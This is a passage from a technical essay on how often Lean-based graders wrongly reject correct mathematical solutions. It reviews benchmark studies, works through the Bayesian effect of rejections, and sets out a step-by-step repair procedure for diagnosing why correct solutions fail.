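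Errors clustered here too, more strongly than in LeanSide. The correct proofs averaged six tactics. If each tactic independently had a 56.8% chance of success, about 3% of six-tactic proofs would be entirely correct, compared with the 18% observed. Some of the difference is because many proofs were shorter than six tactics.

The translator also depended heavily on the staff solution in its prompt. When the right tactic was not in that solution, the translator found it only 32% of the time, and about half of its wrong translations were tactics copied from the staff solution. A student who solved the problem differently would have been at a disadvantage, as in LeanSide.

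*LeanTutor* treats almost any compiler error as the student's mistake. The paper acknowledges that the translation may be at fault instead and says that spot checks found this was not a big issue, but it gives no count. Human graders rated the system's feedback only on 21 incorrect proofs that it had translated successfully, so their ratings could not show how often the system tells a student that a correct proof is wrong.

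In *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning* (2026), Mehta, Lu and colleagues compared a later version of their system with human graders on 50 student submissions to one linear algebra problem. The human graders had used a seven-item rubric, and the system's marks on individual items matched theirs 62.1% of the time.

The remaining 38% includes items where the system gave too much credit and items where it gave too little, and only the second kind resembles a false negative. Mehta and colleagues were mainly concerned with excessive credit. Lean will accept a large jump in reasoning if the prover can fill it in, so they added a detector that withholds credit when the Lean proof of one claim covers two or more rubric items. Without the detector, agreement was 57.1%. The detector improved agreement by making the system stricter, so better agreement with human graders does not necessarily mean fewer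 wrongful rejections.

### Competition problems: 97%, 69% and 36%

miniF2F is a widely used test of competition mathematics, with 488 problems stated in both English and Lean. By 2025 researchers had reported that the best autoformalizer translated 97% of the statements correctly and a leading prover proved 69% of the theorems. If the two results were independent, a pipeline combining the two systems would solve 0.97 × 0.69 ≈ 67% of the problems. When Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) built such pipelines for *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, the pipelines solved about 36%.

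They found two main reasons. The 97% came from a language model that compared the translations with the originals and missed changes in meaning. When Lean experts checked the same autoformalizer's output, they accepted only about 66%. The provers' scores were also inflated, because many of the benchmark's Lean statements were easier than the English problems. Some omitted part of the problem or added a helpful assumption. A faithful translation of those problems gives the prover a harder theorem.

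Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements, including 16 that were impossible to prove, and reran the pipelines. The table shows results on the test half of the benchmark with Kimina, the better of the two specialized autoformalizers. "Strict" means that experts gave no credit if the theorem oversimplified the original problem.

| Prover | Original, any accepted proof | Original, strict | Corrected, any accepted proof | Corrected, strict |
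|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 60.2% | 35.2% | 62.3% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 69.7% | 40.2% | 63.5% | 60.2% |
| Goedel-V2 | 77.5% | 49.2% | 74.2% | 69.7% |

With the Kimina prover, Lean accepted a proof for 60% of the original problems, but strict grading reduced this to 35% because people rejected some of the proofs Lean had accepted. In a grader, the proofs behind that 25-point difference would be potential false acceptances, which is one reason why 36% success does not mean 64% false negatives.

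A more basic reason is that nobody submitted any solutions. The pipeline received a problem and had to find its own proof, so a failure may only mean that the problem was too hard for the prover. The experiment is more relevant to graders that check only final answers. When a problem asks for an answer, the corrected version used in the table includes it in the English text, so the pipeline's task is much like confirming a correct answer. The best pair produced no accepted proof for 26% of the test problems, and an answer-checking grader built from the same models might have had a similar false-negative rate.

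That figure is now out of date. In September 2026 *Magenta* produced Lean proofs for the answers to all 93 problems in three recent high-school competitions, with each of four models doing the initial reasoning. Unlike the 2025 pipelines, it reads Lean's error messages and retries, using a language model to choose between repairing the Lean code and rethinking the mathematics. The system writes its own solutions and can change its answer, so this result isn't a false-negative rate either. But it shows that Lean tools can now verify correct numerical answers at this level nearly every time if they are allowed enough attempts. Checking someone else's whole proof is a different task, because the grader can't replace a difficult argument with an easier one.

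### Informal proofs and Lean code in the Ramanujan Challenge

The Ramanujan Challenge asked for proofs of formulas involving constants such as π, at the level of research in number theory. It ran from July to August 2026. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, report separate human verdicts on the informal proof and on the accompanying code for 137 submissions to the eight main questions (the same number as in the LeanSide study, by coincidence):

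| Verdict | Informal proof | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 25 |
| Partial | 30 | 65 |
| Major issues | 53 | 30 |
| No code | – | 17 |

The code was written in Lean, ordinary programming languages or computer algebra systems, but all 25 correct entries used Lean. To count as correct, Lean code had to compile, use definitions that matched the problem, and prove everything it relied on. Code that assumed a known theorem as an axiom counted as partially correct at best. Reviewers of informal proofs were more lenient about steps that follow easily from standard methods.

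Some participants left gaps in their Lean code by using `sorry` or adding axioms. None of that code was correct, and only 11% of the accompanying informal proofs were. Among submissions without such gaps, 58% of the Lean code and 49% of the informal proofs were correct. These percentages imply about 43 submissions without gaps, of which 25 had correct code and 21 had correct informal proofs. At least four submissions therefore had correct Lean code but an informal proof that the reviewers did not rate as correct. In about 18 submissions, the Lean code had no visible gaps but was not correct, so searching for `sorry` is not enough to establish that a formal proof is complete.

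It also follows that at least 33 of the 54 correct informal proofs, or 61%, came without correct Lean code, so requiring a finished formal proof would have excluded most of them. The 61% is not a false-negative rate, because the participants supplied the code themselves and no common pipeline translated their proofs. Some never tried Lean, and others formalized only part of the argument. The first correct solutions to three of the eight questions had no Lean code.

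The reference grades are also less independent than they look. Only one person evaluated each part of a submission. The reviewers used AI summaries for everything except the Lean code, used a coding assistant for some parts, and discussed their verdicts when a submission included Lean. Some participants entered many times, and two people sent in 15 of the 17 submissions without code.

Sorani and colleagues measured how often language models rejected correct informal proofs when used as automatic graders. Three models judged each proof twice, once without help and once with AI-written summaries that drew partly on the results of running the code, including Lean builds. With the summaries, the models passed fewer flawed proofs, but the share of correct proofs they marked down rose from 28% to 36%, so evidence from Lean doesn't necessarily make a language model fairer to correct proofs.

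### The missing olympiad study

No published study seems to have run a formalize-then-check grader on human-graded olympiad proofs, such as the 1,000 in IMO-GradingBench, and reported how many correct proofs the grader rejected. The closest experiments lack either the human grades or the submitted proofs.

*LeanPRM* used Lean to label thousands of informal proofs, nearly all for problems from two large collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook, but no person graded them. The final corpus also leaves out every proof whose first failure was in the formalization. This filter and the other quality controls reduced the pool from 13,007 proofs to 10,634. Removing such failures makes sense for training data, but a study of false negatives would need to keep them.

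*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right task. Lean experts wrote formal statements for 60 olympiad-style problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the formal statement and a correct informal proof, and had to write the Lean proof. This removes the risk of mistranslating the statement, leaving only the argument to translate.

| Proofs that Lean accepted | Basic problems | Advanced problems |
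|---|---|---|
| Average for a single attempt | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| At least one success in 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |

A grader built this way would have rejected at least 95% of these correct proofs on a single attempt. With 128 attempts, it would have verified only 7 of the 60. The informal proof hardly helped, since the model solved as many problems in 128 attempts without it. Kung and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is writing valid Lean code, not the mathematics.

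These numbers are a poor guide to what a good grader could do today. The model wrote each Lean proof in a single attempt, without seeing the compiler's error messages. When Kung and colleagues gave the same model an agent framework that splits a theorem into lemmas, reads the errors and tries again, it proved 83.3% of the basic problems and 56.7% of the advanced ones without any informal proof. That was in June 2026, and both models and tools have improved since. But the agent could prove each theorem by any method, while a grader has to follow the argument it is given. The single-attempt experiment also used one reference proof for each problem, which is probably tidier than what contestants or models write.

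## What a rejection says about whether the answer is right

A rejection is evidence of an error only if the grader would probably have accepted a correct solution. Kung and colleagues' single-attempt setup would have rejected 95% of correct proofs, so a rejection from it is almost no evidence that a proof is wrong. Even when a grader accepts most correct solutions, the chance that a rejected solution is correct depends on what share of all the solutions were correct.

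### How much a rejection lowers the chance

With p for the share of solutions that are correct, b for the false-negative rate and a for the false-acceptance rate, the formula given earlier is

P(correct | rejected) = pb / [pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

The table applies this formula to invented values, with a = 0.02 throughout:

| Share of solutions correct | Chance that a rejected solution is correct, if b = 0.20 | The same, if b = 0.72 |
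|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 24% |
| 91% | 67% | 88% |

If 30% of solutions are correct (p = 0.30) and the grader rejects 20% of the correct ones (b = 0.20), a rejected solution has an 8% chance of being correct, so scoring it as wrong is usually right. With p = 0.91 and b = 0.72, a rejected solution still has an 88% chance of being correct, so scoring it as wrong would usually be a mistake.

A rejection multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by b/(1 − a), which is about 0.2 if b = 0.20 and about 0.73 if b = 0.72. If b equals 1 − a, the grader rejects correct and incorrect solutions equally often, so a rejection gives no evidence about whether a solution is correct. The odds after a rejection also depend on p. At p = 0.91, a rejected solution is more likely right than wrong even if the false-negative rate b is only 10%.

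High values of b are realistic for low-compute pipelines that check final answers. Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, gave a 7B prover one attempt at each candidate answer. It proved the statement for the right answer 31.4% of the time on MATH-500 and 14.5% of the time on a set of AMC problems, from a US high-school competition. Across their experiments, it proved the statement for a wrong answer about 7% of the time. A failed proof therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 0.69/0.93 = 0.74 on MATH-500 and 0.92 on the AMC problems. An answer that started with a 50% chance of being right would still have a 42% chance after Lean rejected it on MATH-500, and a 48% chance on the AMC problems.

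### The same pipeline with four different solvers

Lin and colleagues ran one Lean pipeline on answers from four solvers of very different strength, so their results show the effect of p in real data. Each solver answered 630 competition problems eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the problems, and a 4B prover had up to eight attempts at each. If Lean accepted nothing, the system used the solver's most common answer.

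Their paper doesn't report how often these fallback answers were right, but its other figures imply it. With the weakest solver, Lean accepted the right answer on 42.1% of problems and the whole system was right on 59.5%, so fallback answers were right on 17.4% of all problems. About 1% of the answers that Lean accepted were wrong, so it accepted nothing on about 57.5% of problems. The fallback answer was therefore right 17.4/57.5 = 30% of the time. The same calculation for every solver gives:

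| Solver | Most common answer right, all problems | Most common answer right, when Lean accepted nothing | Right majority answers for which Lean accepted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53% | 30% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68% | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80% | 68% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 91% | 51% |

For the weakest solver, a missing proof was a useful warning. For the strongest, it hardly mattered.

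The last column is close to a false-negative rate, and it rises with the strength of the solver even though the translator and prover stayed the same. This is probably because a weak solver gets mostly easy problems right, and Lean can verify those too. A stronger solver also gets harder problems right, and the prover fails more often on those. The false-negative rate would therefore probably be higher for a stronger model, rather than fixed as in the earlier invented tables. If so, an evaluator who measures b on one model's solutions and applies it to a stronger model will underestimate how many of the stronger model's rejected solutions are correct.

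### What Lean proved on MATH-500

Bourigault and colleagues recorded what happened to each answer in much more detail. They used 378 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, leaving out proof questions, problems that need a diagram, and those with answers that a program couldn't compare reliably. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, now an old model, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. They grouped equivalent answers into classes, so that 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 count as one answer, and weighted each class by its share of the 32 solutions.

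For each of the four most common classes, a 7B coding model wrote four Lean statements and had one chance to repair any that failed to elaborate. Lean then ran a fixed list of standard tactics to try to prove the statements, with a limit of 20 seconds per script and no help from a language model.

An answer counted as right if it matched the known answer to the problem. No expert graded the reasoning, so the results apply only to graders that check final answers.

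Every class ended with one of the five statuses from unformalized to proved, and Bourigault and colleagues combined these into three measures for each problem:

- Typed coverage is the total weight of the classes whose Lean statement elaborated, even if Lean didn't prove it.
- Proved coverage is the total weight of the classes that Lean proved.
- The formal margin is the weight of the heaviest proved class minus the weight of the heaviest unproved one.

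In the earlier example, 20 of 32 solutions end in 1/2, the other 12 end in 3/4, and Lean proves only 3/4. If the statement for 1/2 fails to elaborate, typed coverage and proved coverage are both 12/32 = 0.375, and the margin is 12/32 − 20/32 = −0.25. If that statement elaborates but Lean can't prove it, typed coverage rises to 1, while proved coverage and the margin stay the same. The negative margin means most of the solver's attempts end in an answer that Lean hasn't proved.

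Lean proved at least one answer for 105 of the 378 problems (28%). How often the proved answer was right depended strongly on proved coverage:

| Proved coverage | Problems | Problems with a proof | Heaviest proved answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 283 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.75 or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

Bourigault and colleagues call this a "coverage cliff". The 20% comes from only ten proofs, two of them for the right answer, and its 95% interval is about 6% to 51%. That is still far below the 90% to 99% interval for the 85 problems at the top. Grouping the problems by margin gives a similar result. The proved answer was right 98% of the time when the margin was at least 0.5 and in only one case out of ten when it was negative.

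Much of the cliff probably comes from the votes rather than from Lean. If nearly all of the 32 solutions agree on an answer, it is probably right whether or not Lean can prove it, and an answer that only one or two solutions reached is probably wrong. Without Lean, accepting the most common answer only when enough solutions agreed on it gave 97% accuracy on the 89% of problems it answered. Requiring high proved coverage gave about the same accuracy but answered far fewer problems.

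A missing proof was also weak evidence here that an answer was wrong. The most common answer was right on about 91% of the problems, or roughly 344. Even if it was right on all 105 problems with a proof, it was also right on at least 239 of the 273 without one (87%).

### When a proof should override the vote

Choosing any proved answer over the most common one slightly lowered the accuracy of Bourigault and colleagues' system, from 91.0% to 89.1%. Zhou and colleagues (2024) had more success earlier, in *Don't Trust: Verify*. They translated solutions into Isabelle, another proof assistant, and used the result to reject some of them automatically. Their method beat majority voting by more than 12% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

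*FANS* applied the idea with Lean in 2025. It chooses from the answers that Lean proves, and if Lean proves none, it uses a majority vote or the score of a reward model, a model trained to rate solutions. With the weak solver Mistral-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 33.8% with majority voting to 36.4%. With a much stronger Qwen solver and a reward model, accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 81.8%. *FANS* could also ignore a proved answer that had too few votes, in case the translation was wrong. This was a simple version of the safeguard that Bourigault and colleagues later built into their margin.

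Whether proofs improve on the vote depends on how often the proved answers are right. In Lin and colleagues' system, about 1% of accepted answers were wrong, and Lean raised the weakest solver's accuracy from 52.9% to 59.5%. In Bourigault and colleagues' main experiment, the heaviest proved answer was wrong on 15 of 105 problems (14%), while the vote was wrong on 9% of all problems. The 7B coding model was much worse at translating problems than the frontier model Lin and colleagues used.

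One of its failures came from a problem about an equilateral triangle inscribed in a parabola. The right answer is 16√3, and 28 of the 32 solutions reached it, but the Lean statement for that answer didn't elaborate. One solution gave 16, which the coding model translated as "16 = 16", and Lean proved it immediately. The prompt explicitly prohibited such identities.

Lean proved 314 statements in the main experiment, and an automated check classified 23% of them as trivial identities. Another 33% were true statements about divisors, existence and similar topics, which often had little to do with the question. For example, for a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was that some number n is greater than 125 and equal to 129. About 40% were substantial arithmetic claims, such as 2 · 2003 − 1 = 4005 for the 2003rd odd number.

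One person then read 45 of the statements to judge whether they were faithful to the problem. All six arithmetic claims in this sample were faithful, and none of the six statements about divisors or existence were. Bourigault and colleagues weighted these results by how common each kind of statement was, and estimate that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. With six examples of a kind and a single reader, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. The estimate still suggests that many right answers passed because of an irrelevant statement and would have been rejected by a stricter grader.

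### Status counts are not causes of false negatives

The status counts cover 1,403 answer classes:

| Final status | Classes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unformalized | 741 | 53% |
| Ill-typed | 251 | 18% |
| Well formed but unproved | 271 | 19% |
| Timed out | 0 | 0% |
| Proved | 140 | 10% |

The counts don't show that translation causes most false negatives and proof search causes few, because most of the classes are wrong answers. At most one class per problem can be right, so at least 1,025 of the 1,403 were wrong, and a good grader should leave those unproved. The pipeline also attempted only the four most common answers to each problem, so the unformalized group includes rarer answers that it never tried to translate. To find the causes of false negatives, Bourigault and colleagues would have needed a separate count for right answers that the pipeline attempted.

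The absence of timeouts is also misleading. A standard tactic usually succeeds or fails well within 20 seconds, so a true statement that is too hard for the tactics ends up as "well formed but unproved". Some of those 271 classes may be correct answers that a better prover would have verified.

Average proved coverage also varied with difficulty and subject. It fell from 0.44 on the easiest problems to 0.16 on the hardest. It was 0.31 in number theory but only 0.05 in calculus and analysis, where Lean proved an answer for two of 23 problems. A missing proof in calculus was therefore almost no evidence about whether the answer was right.

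When Bourigault and colleagues kept the solutions and tactics the same but switched the translator to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, Lean proved at least one answer for 79% of the problems instead of 28%. The proved answer was right 86% of the time, as often as before. With the 32B version, Lean proved at least one answer for only 64% of the problems. The 32B model's statements elaborated about as often as the 8B model's, but the tactics proved fewer of them.

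Bourigault and colleagues conclude that training on Lean proofs matters more than model size. That explains why both Lean-trained models beat the general coding model, but not why the smaller one did better. Perhaps the 8B model wrote statements that were easier to prove, which would be an advantage only if they were also faithful.

All of these translators are weak by current standards, as the competition results in *Magenta* show. *Magenta* acknowledges, however, that a proof guarantees an answer only if the system translated the problem faithfully. If a grader failed to verify only 2% of right answers, a rejection would be much stronger evidence that the answer was wrong. With p = 0.91 and a = 0.02 as before, the chance that a rejected answer was right would be 17% instead of 88%.

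### Certifying a rule instead of an answer

Bourigault and colleagues' proof, illustrated earlier with 1/2 and 3/4, means that the Lean record alone can't rule out an answer that Lean left unresolved. Feng and Shi remove part of this ambiguity by translating the problem with one candidate answer and then editing the other candidates into the same Lean statement. With answers from Gemini 3 Pro on MATH-500, the statement for the right answer elaborated 98.7% of the time, compared with 87.3% when they translated every answer separately. This makes a right answer much less likely to be left unresolved just because its translation failed.

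A shared statement can also help detect a bad translation. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts two different ones, the statement must be wrong. Lin and colleagues found such statements for 1.8% of their problems, even with GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator. But if Lean accepts only one answer, the prover may still have failed to prove the others.

Nobody can certify a single answer from the Lean record, but researchers can measure how often a rule for accepting answers is wrong. CovCal, a method by Bourigault and colleagues, accepts the heaviest proved answer only if typed coverage, proved coverage and the margin all reach set thresholds. It never accepts an answer if Lean has proved two different ones for the same problem. The researchers apply the rule to problems with known answers, count its mistakes, and calculate an upper limit on its true error rate with 95% confidence. If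 the limit is 15% or less, they use the rule on new problems. Otherwise, CovCal abstains on all of them.

The limit has to allow for all 125 combinations of thresholds that the researchers tried, using five values for each threshold. In one split of the data, the most promising combination accepted 35 answers, of which one was wrong. If the researchers had fixed that combination in advance, the upper limit would have been about 13%, which is low enough. Allowing for the other 124 combinations raised the limit to 26%, so the method abstained. This adjustment is why, with the original translator, only the procedure that chose the thresholds on separate problems succeeded.

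In the 12 splits where it did, it accepted about 21% of the test problems, and 93% of the accepted answers were right. With the 8B Goedel model as translator, even the stricter procedure succeeded in 17 of 20 splits, accepting about 48% of problems with 98% accuracy. The guarantee covers only accepted answers to new problems of the same kind. For answers it doesn't accept, the system needs another method, such as the majority vote or, in training, a substitute reward like the one in *JURY-RL* (2026).

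The certificate did not help on harder problems. Bourigault and colleagues tried the original translator on the 199 most difficult MATH-500 problems and on 164 problems from the AMC and the harder AIME competition, with a stricter error limit of 10%, and both procedures abstained on every problem. The majority vote was right only 40% of the time on the AMC and AIME problems, so a reliable check would have been much more useful there than on MATH-500.

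## Why correct solutions are lost, and which losses better tools remove

To find out why a grader rejected a correct solution, an evaluator has to fix one part of the pipeline at a time until the solution passes. Status counts like those from MATH-500 show the stage at which an answer stopped, and Lean's error messages add some detail about what went wrong there, but neither identifies the cause.

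### One error message, several causes

Suppose a solution contains the step "since x > 1, we have x² > x". The pipeline writes this in Lean and tries to prove it with `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hx : 1 < x) : x < x ^ 2 := by
  linarith
```

Lean returns the error "linarith failed to find a contradiction" because the tactic treats x² as unrelated to x. The step is true, and `nlinarith`, a stronger tactic that also multiplies hypotheses together, proves it. But the same message would appear if the autoformalizer had left out `hx`, which makes the claim false at x = 1/2, or if the student had wrongly written x² > 2x. The message therefore doesn't show whether the prover, the autoformalizer or the student is at fault.

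Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, sorted such messages on a very large scale while building training data for a prover. They started with 852,641 machine-translated problems and gave a prover two attempts at each. It failed on 612,817 of them (72%), with these errors:

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| A tactic such as `linarith` or `simp` failed | 30.0% |
| The code used a field that the object does not have | 15.2% |
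| Some goals remained unproved | 14.7% |
| Types did not match, such as a natural number in place of an integer | 11.6% |
| The code used an unknown name, typically an invented theorem | 10.8% |
| Lean could not infer a required property, such as finiteness | 8.0% |
| Other | 9.7% |

The largest class is also one of the least informative, since it would include all three versions of the x² example. An unknown name looks more like a translation mistake, though it can also be the name of a real theorem that nobody has added to Mathlib. Models wrote all of these proofs, so the shares don't show why people's correct solutions fail.

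### Four repairs in a fixed order

A more reliable method is to take every correct solution that the grader rejected and try these repairs in turn:

1. Rerun the proof search with much more time, perhaps ten times the original limit. Keep the saved translation, because a new one might pass for unrelated reasons. If the solution now passes, the cause was a prover timeout.
2. Replace the formal statement of the problem with one that an expert has written, and let the pipeline translate the solution again. A pass now points to a statement mistranslation. To allow for luck, retranslate the solution equally often under the old statement.
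3. Add the definitions and lemmas that the solution relies on and Mathlib lacks. If that works, the cause was missing library support. The lemmas must be results that the solution is entitled to cite, not the steps it is supposed to prove.
4. Replace the translation of the proof with an expert's. If the solution passes only now, the cause was an autoformalizer error. The expert has to keep the solution's gaps and leave them for the prover to fill.

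The evaluator adds the repairs one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place, and records the repair after which the solution first passes. If the solution still fails after every repair, it goes back to the graders in a blind batch with other solutions.

For the 60 rejections among 300 correct solutions, the result might look like this:

| First repair that works | Solutions | Share of the 60 | Share of all 300 |
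|---|---|---|---|
| More time | 8 | 13% | 2.7% |
| Expert's statement | 18 | 30% | 6.0% |
| Library additions | 9 | 15% | 3.0% |
| Expert's translation of the proof | 21 | 35% | 7.0% |
| None; sent for regrading | 4 | 7% | 1.3% |
| **Total** | **60** | **100%** | **20.0%** |

The last column is the most useful because its entries add up to the false-negative rate. With more time and correct statements, the pipeline would reject 34 of the 300 solutions, or 11.3%. If the graders decide that the four unresolved solutions were wrong, those four are removed from both counts and the original rate becomes 56/296 = 18.9%.

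The evaluator should also report how many problems each row covers. In the earlier breakdown by problem, the grader rejected eight of the ten solutions to each of two problems. If a bad statement was responsible for both problems' rejections, correcting two statements would recover 16 of the 18 solutions in that row. The 21 solutions that needed a new translation might each have a different fault.

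Row four includes both code that failed to elaborate and code that elaborated but changed the meaning of a step. The pipeline's log is enough to tell them apart. The log can't show whether the expert improved the proof while translating it, so the evaluator should try the same repairs on some of the incorrect controls. If a wrong solution passes after an expert translates it, the expert probably corrected the error.

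### When a solution needs two repairs

Suppose five of the nine solutions in the library row also needed the expert's statement. With the statement repaired first, they still fail, and they pass only when the evaluator adds the missing lemmas. If the lemmas come first, the same five pass when the statement changes:

| Repair | Statement before library | Library before statement |
|---|---|---|
| More time | 8 | 8 |
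| Expert's statement | 18 (6.0%) | 23 (7.7%) |
| Library additions | 9 (3.0%) | 4 (1.3%) |
| Expert's translation | 21 | 21 |

Library gaps now appear to cause less than half as many losses, although the pipeline has not changed. A solution that needs two repairs always counts towards the later repair.

The opposite happens when either of two repairs would be enough. For example, a solution might pass either with extra time or with an expert's translation that breaks a slow step into two quick ones. Because the evaluator tries extra time first, this solution counts as a timeout.

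To identify solutions that need two repairs, the evaluator can remove the earlier repairs one at a time after each rescue and check whether the solution still passes. In the example, this takes 18 + 18 + 63 = 99 extra runs and no additional expert work. The report can then list the five such solutions in a separate row, "statement and library together". Finding solutions that either of two repairs would rescue takes more expert work, because experts would have to translate proofs that have already passed, so the evaluator will usually have to check only a random sample. The report should state the order of the repairs in any case.

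### Diagnosis without an expert

Cabral, Do and colleagues (2025), in *ProofFlow*, automated a similar diagnosis. Their pipeline splits a proof into steps, records which earlier steps each one uses, and translates every step as a separate lemma that can use only those. It then looks for the source of any failure:

1. A language model scores how faithful the translation is, from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.6, the pipeline attributes the failure to the translator.
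2. If the translation passes, a prover tries to prove the lemma. If it succeeds, the step has no error.
3. If it fails, the pipeline tries to prove the lemma's negation. A proof of the negation means that the original text was wrong or imprecise. Otherwise the pipeline attributes the failure to the prover.

They ran this on 184 undergraduate theorems with written proofs, using one set of models without extended reasoning and another set with it:

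| Source of error | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% of steps | 53.3% |
| Translation | 46.5% | 38.9% |
| Proof search | 19.6% | 5.6% |
| Original text | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The better models reduced proof-search failures by more than two-thirds but translation failures by only a sixth.

The 38.9% includes steps that a grader relying on Lean alone would have passed, rightly or wrongly, so it is not the share that such a grader would have rejected because of bad translation. With the better models, Lean accepted 74.2% of all steps, but the diagnosis found only 53.3% free of error. So for at least a fifth of the steps, Lean accepted code that the model had scored as an unfaithful translation.

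The faithfulness score may also be too strict. Cabral and colleagues adapted it from an earlier tool, LeanScorer, and kept its cut-off of 0.6. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) compared LeanScorer with three human reviewers on 59 statements translated by a strong system. Its figures imply that LeanScorer rejected 14 translations that compiled, and that a majority of the reviewers agreed with only three of those rejections. The sample is small and consists of statements rather than proof steps, but it suggests that some of the translations counted as errors in *ProofFlow* were acceptable.

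The whole-proof results are closer to a false-negative rate. Every step passed Lean in 37.5% of the 184 proofs, so a grader that required every step to pass would have rejected the other 115. Most of these were presumably correct, since the researchers had curated the collection by hand, but they knowingly left in some flawed proofs, and no independent expert graded the proofs.

### LeanPRM: proofs written twice

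*LeanPRM*, published in October 2026, has the most direct evidence on how often sound reasoning fails in Lean for formal reasons. The researchers started from about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean, so the pipeline could not mistranslate a problem. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote one proof of each theorem in numbered steps, each pairing a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code that carries it out. The researchers hid Lean's output from the model so that it would not correct the mistakes they wanted to label.

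Lean compiled each proof. The steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect. A second model call then read the error message and decided whether the fault was in the mathematics or only in the code. It had one chance to repair superficial faults in the code, and it assigned the remaining errors to one of ten classes. Six classes are mathematical:

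- unjustified assumptions
- invalid inequality bounds
- wrong examples or constructions
- missing cases or conditions
- false algebraic identities
- errors in modular arithmetic or divisibility

The other four classes are formal: a lemma whose hypotheses don't hold as stated, a rewrite in the wrong direction, a tactic that cannot prove its goal, and everything else.

One of the rejected proofs shows that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. It writes n as dk and uses the fact that x − y always divides x^k − y^k. In simplified form, the Lean code for this fact is:

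```lean
have h1 (x y : ℕ) : x - y ∣ x ^ k - y ^ k :=
  nat_sub_dvd_pow_sub_pow x y k
```

The argument is correct and the lemma exists, but the installed version of Mathlib did not accept this form of its name, so this step and the two after it were labeled "incorrect". The second model classified the error as a lemma whose hypotheses don't hold, although the hypotheses were fine and its instructions allowed it to repair a renamed lemma. Even a capable model that reads the error message can get the cause wrong.

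In the blind audit mentioned earlier, the model judge, Claude Opus 5, gave usable answers for 99 proofs:

| Lean-based label | No error found | Error found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51 | 1 | 52 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| **Total** | **71** | **28** | **99** |

The judge considered 71 proofs sound, and 20 of those (28%) had the label "incorrect". Because the sample was stratified, the 28% depends on how many proofs the researchers chose to take from each group, so it is not a reliable estimate of the false-negative rate, even with a model in place of the experts. If they had drawn 80 proofs labelled correct and 20 labelled incorrect, and the judge had disputed the same proportion of each, the figure would have been about 10%.

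A rate for the whole pool has to weight each group by its size. The pool had 13,007 proofs, and the final collection has 6,370 labelled correct. If the later filters removed only proofs labelled incorrect, which the published figures support, about 6,637 proofs in the pool were labelled incorrect. The judge's results would then imply about 6,250 sound proofs labelled correct and 2,820 sound proofs labelled incorrect, for a rate of 31%. Because the audit covered only 47 proofs labelled incorrect, anything from about 24% to 38% is plausible. These estimates also assume that the sample was random within each label. *LeanPRM* doesn't describe the strata, and if they included error classes, rare kinds of failure may be overrepresented.

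In a second audit, the judge looked at 30 failing steps from each of six classes:

| Class of the first failing step | Steps judged sound | Share of proofs labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Formal: rewrite in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 (93%) | 2.7% |
| Formal: misapplied lemma | 26 of 30 (87%) | 9.2% |
| Formal: other | 26 of 30 (87%) | 9.5% |
| Formal: tactic that cannot prove its goal | 23 of 30 (77%) | 13.4% |
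| Mathematical: unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 (43%) | 21.3% |
| Mathematical: invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 (43%) | 11.3% |

Most steps in the formal classes were sound, and the researchers removed those proofs from their training data. The 43% of steps that were sound in the two mathematical classes are more worrying, because the second model had misclassified most of them and their proofs stayed in the training data. A proof with a sound step may still have an error elsewhere, though.

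The judge was a model from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, so it may miss the kinds of error they make. The 31% also comes from a model that wrote its Lean code without feedback, whereas a good grader would show the translator Lean's errors and let it try again. But *LeanPRM*'s translator had two advantages that a grader lacks. It started with a correct formal statement, and it was translating its own informal proof, so it didn't have to work out what another writer meant.

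### Proof search

Timeouts are the easiest losses to reduce, because doing so takes only a larger compute budget or a better prover. Leang and colleagues tested their 32B prover on PutnamBench, which has 672 university competition problems. It solved 48 with 32 attempts per problem, 59 with 64 attempts and 93 with 2,048. On the easier miniF2F problems, going from 32 to 2,048 attempts raised its success rate only from 89.8% to 93.0%. Extra attempts should therefore recover more solutions when the problems are hard, but the compute required rises quickly.

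Giving a prover Lean's error messages can help as much as doubling its number of attempts. With 32 attempts, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 43 PutnamBench problems without error messages and 57 with them.

These provers had to find whole proofs, while a grader only has to fill the gaps in a solution, which is usually easier. Leang and colleagues had models turn failed problems into simpler ones, each built around the step that had gone wrong. Lean verified proofs for 79% of the simpler problems, compared with 28% of the original problems. The new problems were simpler in other ways too, so having less to fill in is not the only reason for the higher rate.

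Armstrong's formalizations of whole research papers show that much stronger systems now exist. I expect a frontier model that can read error messages and retry to fail on few correct steps in ordinary coursework and competition solutions. Timeouts will remain where each solution gets little compute, particularly in training runs that grade millions of solutions.

### Code that does not elaborate

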